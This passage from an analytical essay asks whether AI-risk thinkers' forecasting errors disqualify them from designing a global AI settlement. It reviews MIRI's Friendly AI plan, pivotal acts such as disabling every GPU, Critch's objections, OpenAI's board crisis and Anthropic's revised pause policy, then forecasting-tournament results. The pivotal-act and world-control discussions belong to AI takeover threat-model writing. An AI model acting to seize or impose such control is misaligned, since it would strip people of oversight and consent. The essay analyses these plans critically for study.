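Overconfidence makes this danger worse because it changes how people act on their values. Someone who is 99% sure about each of the 15 practices will see an 86% chance that none is a catastrophe, and may see little harm in making them permanent.

### Soares's reply: act first, then hand over

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares also asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. He would like a healthy worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't expect one and distrusts design by committee. In his view, the job therefore falls to whoever is in a position to act when the danger comes.

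Soares wants that small group to first end the period in which somebody could destroy the world with AGI. It should then pass the question of what the future should be like to a process that allows moral growth, and make no lasting decisions before then. Humanity could reflect for as long as it needed, though Soares would prefer a short reflection if that were enough. He thinks it might take little calendar time if aligned AI systems, or human minds copied into computers, did much of the thinking.

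This is a good answer to critics who assume that anyone willing to act alone must want to impose their own tastes on everybody. It also means that failed forecasts count against only part of his plan. They cast doubt on the group's belief that it has to act, because that belief depends on how near and how likely the danger is, but they are weak evidence of whether its members really intend to hand over power.

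Two commenters on the essay raised different difficulties. One disagreed with Soares, and thought that planning a pivotal act was dangerous and that nobody yet knew whether worldwide collaboration was feasible. This commenter expected major states to have access to dangerous AI before small groups or individuals did, so the states could first make an agreement and then stop the technology from spreading. The other strongly endorsed the essay and shared Soares's fear of lock-in, but struggled with the possibility that a future left free could contain torture. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would see an open-ended process as a moral choice, and possibly a terrible one.

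### Does competence bring restraint?

Soares expects the small group to keep its promise, partly because he thinks people competent enough to solve alignment also tend to show restraint. As far as he knows, every serious alignment researcher is trying to avoid dictating the future. He says they treat equality, moral humility and concern for future minds as givens.

He doesn't measure how strongly competence and restraint are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.4, the middle value in the earlier table, and the group's leader is two standard deviations above average in competence. We would then expect the leader to be 0.8 standard deviations above average in restraint. If both traits follow a bell curve, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance that the leader had less restraint than the average person. Even average restraint may be far too little for someone who controls the world.

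Moral beliefs don't guarantee moral behaviour either. Pierson mentions research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to think that everyone should donate to charity, but did not donate more themselves. Giving up control of the world is a far larger sacrifice than giving up part of a salary, and the researchers Soares describes, though they may be sincere, have never faced that choice.

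The researchers who solve alignment might never get to decide how to use the result, because the person in charge could be a chief executive or a general who employs them. They would then have the competence that Soares relies on, but not the power. His argument is much more convincing if the same people solve alignment and decide how to use it.

### Is a good process easy to find?

Soares also says that finding a process to hand over to "doesn't seem that tricky". He thinks there are many careful, indirect ways to do it, and that humanity could take its time once the danger was over.

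William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *Better Futures*, agrees with part of this. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards something close to the best outcome. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and society would make its major decisions thoughtfully. We can therefore know something about a good process without knowing where it should lead.

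Turning that description into working institutions is harder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that, even as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Soares's process might have to work in such a society. If AI beings could vote and their owners could copy them, whoever had the most computers might win every election. If they couldn't vote but had interests of their own, the process would begin by excluding most of those it affected.

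Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, identifies other ways the procedure can change the result. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. People may vote to show loyalty to their group instead of saying what they think is right. The date also matters, because people bargaining today might be content with a comfortable life but want whole galaxies if they were already immensely rich. Whoever chooses the procedure and the date therefore influences the future, even if they try not to.

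Soares's best defence is that a mistake in the process would matter less if there were plenty of time to correct it. But the group would have that time only if the danger had ended, which requires it to be right in two technical judgments, that its own AI was safe and that nobody else could build a dangerous one.

### The assumptions inside coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, one way to hand over the choice of values. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and would act on those wishes where they agreed. Soares leaves the proposal out of his main argument because, in his experience, many people see such plans as just another political opinion.

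The proposal gives nobody's present opinions the final say, but it depends on demanding technical assumptions. The AI would have to predict how billions of people would respond to arguments they have never heard. Its makers would need to ensure that it acted on those predictions and be able to notice if it didn't. If it learned about people mainly from what they had written, for instance, it might be accurate about people who post a lot online but inaccurate about those who had written nothing. A designer with excellent intentions but false beliefs about how AI systems learn could miss this problem.

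Better technology could not remove the philosophical assumptions. If an AI works out what a devout farmer would want after fully considering every argument against his religion, it may conclude that he would no longer believe in it. If the AI keeps his faith fixed because he would never agree to give it up, it may reach a very different answer. It could use a perfect model of the farmer in both cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill call choices like this free parameters. Others include how much weight to give a person's first intuitions and whether to insist that their preferences be consistent.

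In a footnote, Soares guesses that extrapolating his wishes alone would give nearly the same result as extrapolating everyone's, since his extrapolated self might decide to run the procedure on all of humanity. If that were true of any likely designer, it would hardly matter who the designers were, or how badly they had forecast AI. But it might not be true of a dictator who, even after long reflection, still wanted above all to be worshipped.

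### Would most people converge on the best moral views?

Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a very good future. On this view, the dictator would eventually discover what was valuable and want to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most ordinary people, let alone a dictator, would do this even with superintelligent advisers.

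They accept that people now agree about the value of health and wealth, but both are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. With very advanced technology, someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible and someone who wanted people to get what they prefer might build completely different worlds.

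Their main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a small group's reflection can stand in for everybody's. It matters less for a settlement with modest aims, because Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking what it would take to achieve most of the value the future could contain, and they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve it. People who disagree about the nature of wellbeing can still agree to prevent famine and torture, and a charter that achieved only that would be a great success by the standards of any past century.

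MacAskill has also raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. Both figures are personal judgments, and much of the remaining hope depends on trade. If one group cared most about our own galaxy and another was happy with distant ones, each could get nearly everything it wanted. But the people with the best moral views can trade only if they have something to offer. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them hold those views, and this would be true even if all their forecasts about AI had been right.

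## What happened when people worried about AI risk made plans and built institutions?

Building an institution is much closer to designing an AI settlement than predicting a date is, because it tests the founders' beliefs about power, money and other people's promises as well as their guesses about technology. Three efforts by people worried about AI have left enough of a record to examine: MIRI's plan to build a friendly superintelligence, OpenAI's control by a nonprofit board, and Anthropic's promise to pause.

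We can learn little about a designer's skill from a single institution's score alone. Suppose the correlation in the transfer formula is 0.7, because the tasks are so alike, and keep the earlier guess that skill accounts for 10% of how institutions turn out. A result one standard deviation below average then lowers the designer's expected skill by 0.22 standard deviations (0.7 × √0.1). An equally bad score on three forecasts, with a reliability of 0.29 and a correlation of 0.4, lowers it by about the same amount. But a failed plan leaves more detail than a wrong forecast of a date, which leaves only a wrong number. We can often see which belief was false from the plan's transcripts, the objections people made at the time and the clause that failed.

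### MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. "Friendly AI" was his name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, intended to work out how to build one and then build it. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to do it and that "'Someone' is us".

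Two years later the official wording was more cautious. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, described a compromise he and Yudkowsky had reached over the bylaws. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a superhuman AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. He also acknowledged that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building AI first.

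On 27 October 2013 the two men met three people who had doubts about their strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic (MIRI, 2014). In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe, because he thought the builders had to design for safety from the start. He said the project didn't have to happen at MIRI, but its members would need to be far more worried than any AI developers he knew of.

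The plan therefore depended on a political forecast, that nobody else would take enough care, and a technical one, that a careful team could still build AGI first. Muehlhauser told the meeting that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, and that a design built for safety would look very different. By MIRI's own account, then, the careful team would be taking a slower route with much less money. It could succeed only if everyone else was a long way from AGI or if, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson in 2008, a few deep insights were worth more than all their resources.

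The visitors questioned the plan for different reasons. Karnofsky thought the philosophical problems would be easier to solve once researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on, and that trying to solve them now by pure theory was "kind of weird". Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical work and persuasion. Adding safety later in a project's development would take more technical work, while building it in from the start would take far more persuasion of AI developers. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody could understand how part of it, such as its vision, worked.

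AI companies went on to build large learning systems that nobody fully understands, and researchers now experiment on them, much as Karnofsky expected. But Yudkowsky's main technical claim, that nobody can make such a system safe after it is built, is still open.

### Wei Dai's case against the plan

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025), a cryptographer who began arguing against the plan in 2004, says it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. Dai thus rejects a defense people might offer today, that the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy, since nobody in 2013 could tell how hard it would be.

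His most interesting objection concerns safety problems that are hard to notice or explain, which he calls illegible. A small team working fast and in secret could never have good reason to believe that it had found them all. The plan was therefore pointless if the members understood this and never switched the AI on, and reckless if they switched it on anyway. Dai compares this to cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure, invited the whole field to attack them, and discovered years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. MIRI's team would have been working on a harder problem than the cryptographers, with far fewer people looking for mistakes.

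Dai also objects that the team would have put its own disputed moral philosophy into the AI, and that success would have given a few people power over the whole world. Most of the world would have refused to trust them with it if asked. He also thinks the plan predictably drew others into the race. Shane Legg, for example, first heard about the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

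Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that Yudkowsky had made two separate decisions, to try to build Friendly AI and to tell people about the danger. The talk and the introduction had nothing to do with the decision to try to build it. Byrnes doubts that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guesses that its founders expected MIRI to build nothing powerful. This is a good reply, and it is a problem for Dai, who in 2004 had urged the institute to spend more on "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI", which would also have drawn attention to AGI.

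Byrnes agrees that the other problems are serious, but thinks that any project to build superintelligence would share them. An international laboratory would still need a moral theory, overlook hidden flaws, and leave key staff in a position to seize power. In his view, a critic therefore has to offer something better. Dai proposed delaying AI and using cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of far more intelligent researchers. Byrnes answered that existing geniuses have done more for unsafe AI than for safe AI, so having more of them would probably speed up both.

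Byrnes reaches his conclusion partly because he believes that superintelligence needs ideas but little computing power, and that somebody will therefore build it whatever governments do. This is Yudkowsky's old premise about resources. Without that premise, MIRI's plan has to be better than the alternative of an agreement to build nothing.

### What was the plan, and did MIRI abandon it in time?

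Even people close to MIRI disagree about what it intended. Dai originally wrote that the plan was to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world", and changed this to "world-altering" after two readers discussed it with him. One of them, Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong, the forum that published the essay. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and remembered a plan to work on alignment, create a public field of research and improve the judgment of key decision-makers. He sees an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is going to build powerful AI anyway. The other, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, remembered discussions there of acts like melting every GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI), and being told that using AI to make billions of dollars would be far too small.

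These memories conflict less if they come from different years. Dai is writing about a debate more than twelve years earlier, before Habryka knew the organisation well. Another commenter remembered that around 2016 MIRI deliberately moved from hoping to design an AI that would run the future on humanity's behalf to aiming for a more limited one that would stabilise the world and leave the larger questions for later. The video and the bylaws show that Yudkowsky seriously meant to build Friendly AI, but not that MIRI had resolved to do it alone in all circumstances.

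The best defence is that MIRI stopped. In 2017 it began a new line of research, and from 2018 it kept most of its results confidential. In December 2020 Soares reported limited progress and growing pessimism among senior staff. By 2024, according to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI was prioritising an international agreement to halt AI progress. Habryka thinks this supports the researcher Carl Shulman's prediction that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky had also written earlier that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might switch jobs.

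Few organisations give up their founding purpose as openly as MIRI did, and it deserves credit for that. But its staff gave up on research that was not producing a usable AI, which is much easier than giving up on research that seems about to succeed. Dai thinks it was lucky that the designs fell so far short, because MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if they had almost worked. The team never had to decide whether to abandon research that seemed close to success, so the defence and the accusation are both guesses about what it would have done.

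In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk from AGI, but argues that the people around him relied on him too much without admitting it. He thinks they therefore put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long argument about the design of agents. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. If hundreds of people conceal their deference like this, one man's opinion looks like the considered view of the field.

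A comment beneath that essay lists five strategic mistakes by Yudkowsky, but Dai wrote it too, so it adds no independent support. Two of the charges, that Yudkowsky inspired rivals and that he thought a small team could win while also working on safety, largely repeat the other essay. Dai adds that Yudkowsky overestimated how quickly researchers would solve problems such as decision theory, wrote so confidently that others deferred to him, and still neglects dangers other than a takeover by misaligned AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that a fair comparison is with a world in which Yudkowsky had done nothing, and that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make it possible to persuade people not to build AGI. A third commenter was unsure that world would be worse, because the movement had drawn so many young people into AI.

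MIRI went wrong in its technical forecast, since the theory proved far too hard for a small team. Its political forecast was better. Yudkowsky expected other developers to take too little care, and the companies that later led the field have not clearly proved him wrong. Changing incentives explain very little of what went wrong, because MIRI never had enough money or power to be tempted.

### Critch's argument about intentions

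MIRI's later plan required someone to perform a pivotal act, and Critch thinks that merely intending to perform one does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he argues that a laboratory planning one has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and that other institutions will find such people hard to work with. As the staff grows, they will know one another less well and begin to suspect that some colleagues are not committed to the plan. If they eventually control a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. By then, people who have left the laboratory will have told its rivals about the plan.

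Critch predicts these effects but gives no case in which they occurred. They are plausible, though, and they apply even if the act would have worked perfectly. He also thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act has a gap. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone, so the company does not have to do the whole job by force at the last minute.

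The most common reply is that the outsiders won't act. One commenter said people who favour a unilateral act are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not jointly banned these experiments, even though they can understand the danger much more easily than the danger from AI and no giant industry depends on the work. Wentworth thought a unilateral act was far more likely to succeed than a joint one, even after allowing for the fear it would cause.

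Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gives an example of the alternative. Several states and companies would each build part of a network that detects rogue AI and disables its hardware with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky asked how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all the GPUs only because it was vaguer. He was right that powers created by agreement can still be terrifying. But Critch's point about fear still holds, because a rival has less reason to panic over a treaty its own government is negotiating than over a secret plan to wreck its computers.

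The claim that acting alone is easier also has a problem. Dai points out that if a group burned all the GPUs, everyone would start making new ones the next day. To end the danger, the group would have to keep preventing this for years, against the resistance of every major government, and would in effect become a world government itself. Wentworth's estimate seems to me much too optimistic for such an act.

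### OpenAI and its nonprofit board

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they feared that Google, which owned DeepMind, would end up controlling AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The nonprofit's board was meant to hold the organisation to these promises. Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

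OpenAI's founders had badly underestimated how much money they would need. They announced $1 billion in pledges at the launch and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2019 they had concluded they would need billions, mostly for computing power. They set up a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and left the nonprofit board in control. The design now depended on a political forecast that investors and employees would accept the board's decisions even when a great deal of money was at stake.

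On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but they could do little with it once the staff and the main supplier of computing power were ready to leave.

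A safeguard has to work even when the evidence is disputed and the directors are bad at explaining it. That weakens the directors' best defence, which is that the dismissal was a poor test of the design. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees might have supported directors who showed them evidence of a dangerous AI.

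In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer control the company. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on returns and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the shares. The nonprofit kept formal control through its power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general, whose jobs did not depend on OpenAI, helped preserve that control.

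Incentives caused most of the harm here, but they changed because of a technical mistake. If AGI research had stayed as cheap as the founders expected, they could have funded it with donations, and there would have been no investors for the board to overrule. Constitutional expertise alone would not have revealed this weakness in 2015, because seeing it required both foreseeing the cost of computing power and understanding how large investors affect a charity.

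### Anthropic's promise to pause

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI systems into safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

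Defenders of the designers recommend clauses like this one, which named no year and would apply whenever the danger arrived. But it still relied on predictions. Anthropic expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model had become dangerous. It also hoped competitors would adopt similar policies and governments would eventually make them law, so that it would not have to pause alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about a year, but no law required all three companies to stop at the same point.

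Anthropic weakened the promise in stages. An October 2024 revision included a note that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without adequate ones, and would tell the public if it did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the original commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

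Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements without help.

The main argument for continuing depends on how much more risk rivals would add if a careful company stopped. To use invented numbers, suppose the careful company adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and two careless rivals add three each, for a total of seven. If the careful company stops and each rival's contribution rises to four because nobody is setting a better example, the total rises to eight, and the argument for continuing is sound. If each rises only to 3.2, the total falls to 6.4, and pausing is the better choice. Anthropic has to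 judge which case it is in, and it earns far more money if it decides to continue.

In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy publicly instead of keeping the promise in writing and interpreting it away. The promise had never been irrevocable, and critics of lock-in want some flexibility. But competition was a foreseeable reason for breaking it. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without having promised to, so the promise was most valuable in a close race, which is when Anthropic withdrew it. The main failure was the political forecast, though the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities was a technical problem, and Anthropic's growth made any pause much more expensive in 2026 than it would have been in 2023.

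### Three cases are not a failure rate

These cases are well known largely because they went wrong or changed so much, so they don't show that institutions designed by people worried about AI usually fail. Neither they nor Garfinkel's hand-picked forecasts can be used to estimate a failure rate.

Different people were responsible for these cases. Yudkowsky did not write OpenAI's charter or Anthropic's policy, and Amodei and Karnofsky had questioned MIRI's strategy years before either of them helped to run a rival approach. If their institutions also disappointed, that is weak evidence against Yudkowsky in particular and better evidence that the task is hard, because people who disagreed with him about the technology had difficulty too.

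Some designs have held up. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards of its third safety level when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Its safety policy thus changed what the company did, and the company accepted the added burden. In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, staffed partly by people who had long worried about AI, to test advanced models. It is now called the AI Security Institute, but it still tests new models. Companies have had little reason to fight it because it has few powers.

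The attorneys general did something harder when they helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control despite strong financial pressure. Their authority came from charity law, which OpenAI's founders had not designed and its employees could not escape by moving to Microsoft. A company that wants its promise to survive a change of incentives could likewise give an outsider the legal power to enforce it, and do so before the promise becomes expensive to keep.

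## Whose record should the designers be compared with?

A designer's bad record is a reason to replace them only if the replacement has a better one, and critics of the failed forecasts seldom name a replacement. It is also unclear which record to examine, because a would-be designer of an AI settlement belongs to several groups, some of which have failed much more often than others.

### One case in many classes

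An insurer faces the same difficulty with a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons. Smokers tend to die earlier than marathon runners, so his chance of reaching eighty depends on which group the insurer puts him in. This is the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises whenever we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification.

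Philosophers usually blame the problem on frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the rival views have it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A critic who believes a designer will fail, without counting cases, still has to explain why the belief is so strong, and will probably do so by comparing the designer with somebody.

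Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The smoker then has one chance of reaching eighty given that he smokes, another given that he runs marathons, and a third given both. These figures don't contradict one another, but Hájek concedes that we still have to work out which to act on.

Every detail added to a reference class leaves fewer cases to count, which limits the natural advice to use the narrowest class. If we describe a settlement as a permanent world charter that an AI company wrote and machines enforce, the class is empty. An insurer with a million customers is partly protected from this problem, because it can check its predictions against what happens to smokers, runners and any other large group. A permanent settlement for the whole world is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the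 problem for such cases, though they can keep it small when someone predicts many cases at once.

### Five classes for the same person

Suppose an AI researcher drafts the charter for a council that can halt large training runs. She fits at least five classes.

| The designer as | What the class suggests | What it shares with designing a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecaster | Wrong dates, in recent years mostly too late | The technology |
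| Technological visionary | No usable failure rate | Acting early on an unproven idea |
| Constitution writer | About half of constitutions gone by the age of 18 | The task |
| Treaty negotiator | Texts that last, though some members cheat | The task, with parties who can refuse |
| Revolutionary | Temporary powers that often become permanent | Power over people who never agreed |

The evidence on AI forecasters comes partly from surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift in these surveys towards earlier dates. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they could, they should change them now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the older dates were too late. This isn't conclusive, since survey answers also depend on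 who takes part and how the questions are worded.

We can't give a failure rate for visionaries, because we mostly remember the ones who were right. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone could produce one, but nobody has kept a list of the physicists whose schemes for new sources of energy failed.

Treaty negotiators have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today.

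The worst precedents come from revolutions. In 1793 French revolutionaries wrote a democratic constitution, won a popular vote on it, and then suspended it, supposedly until the war was over, but it never took effect. That precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who plans to seize control in an emergency and hand it over later. There are better precedents, such as George Washington's decision to give up command of his army in 1783 and go home.

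To choose between these classes, we can ask how closely the people in them resemble the designer in task, feedback, incentives and power. Even a small change of task can matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. Most of a designer's questions are conditional, such as what fifteen governments will do if the charter requires ten votes, so a good record on ordinary forecasts may not carry over to them.

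The classes also differ in feedback and incentives. A foreign ministry that negotiates many treaties can learn from the early ones, while few people write a second constitution. Forecasters in a tournament do best by reporting what they believe, whereas revolutionaries keep power as long as they can persuade themselves and others that the emergency continues.

Power seems the most important of the four, because it determines whether anybody can correct the designer's mistakes. It also depends more on the plan than on the person. If the researcher brings her charter to twenty governments that can reject it, she should be compared with treaty negotiators, as one with a doubtful record in a neighbouring field. If her company disables every rival data centre and imposes the same charter, she should be compared with the revolutionaries, even if her forecasting record is excellent.

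### How the best forecasters did on AI

Garfinkel's list shows how Yudkowsky did, but not how other people did on the same questions. The closest thing to a proper comparison is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the Mathematical Olympiad.

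| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Part of the reason the gap was so small may be that the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

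Yudkowsky had given Olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of at least 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure and nearly twice the experts'. Although critics hold his record against him, on this question he did better than the superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records in the world. But he didn't answer the other 37 questions, so nobody can rank him against the field. His supporters therefore have no basis for claiming that he forecasts as well as a superforecaster, nor do his critics for claiming that he forecasts worse than other people who have thought hard about AI.

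The superforecasters also deserve some allowance. Their four errors about AI probably had the same cause, that language models improved faster than expected, so we should not count them as independent. Still, someone who gives Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance is 97.7% confident that it won't happen, and critics usually accuse people who worry about AI of this kind of confidence.

The tournament doesn't support letting one camp draft the settlement because it forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So the superforecasters' misses on AI tests don't show that they are wrong to be calm about extinction. They could have misjudged how quickly AI would learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it.

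Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. But a designer of a lasting settlement has to plan for the years when the trend breaks, and the tournament gives little evidence that anyone is good at that.

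### The experts and the sceptics since then

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Late in 2025 it asked them about a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Four earlier systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The forecast was badly wrong, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

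The panel was probably too cautious again in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

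The same survey included a question about AGI, defined as an affordable system better than nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The experts' range is wide, from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. Nobody can score these dates yet, but the near-term misses are some reason to suspect the dates are too late.

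Some people who doubted AI have documented changing their minds. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and that they might be the wrong tool. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were close. (He also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.) As he says, his claim about the 2025 models was probably true, so his mistake was to doubt that the method could get much better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores from a series of contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, where zero means a tie. The leading AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026, and the second gap could be due to chance.

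Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The best score when people made their forecasts was 72%. Many expected about 90% by the end of the year, but the result was nearer 80%. They had good reasons to expect a higher score, including that AI companies work hard to do well on that test.

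Forecasting errors in either direction can harm a settlement. Yudkowsky's early dates made haste look necessary, while someone who is sure that AGI is decades away may leave the world with no agreement ready when governments need one. If both sides have made large mistakes, we have good reason not to let any one person or camp set the terms alone, whether that is MIRI or a panel of superforecasters. Their mistakes are weaker evidence for preferring one camp to the other.

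There is also no obvious profession to replace the designers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review gave only a 40% chance that expertise matters more in a technical field like machine learning. Better evidence about politics may come from the panel itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions on whether large economies will slide into authoritarianism and whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Once enough such questions have answers, we could compare people on something much closer to the council's work.

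### When a wider group helps

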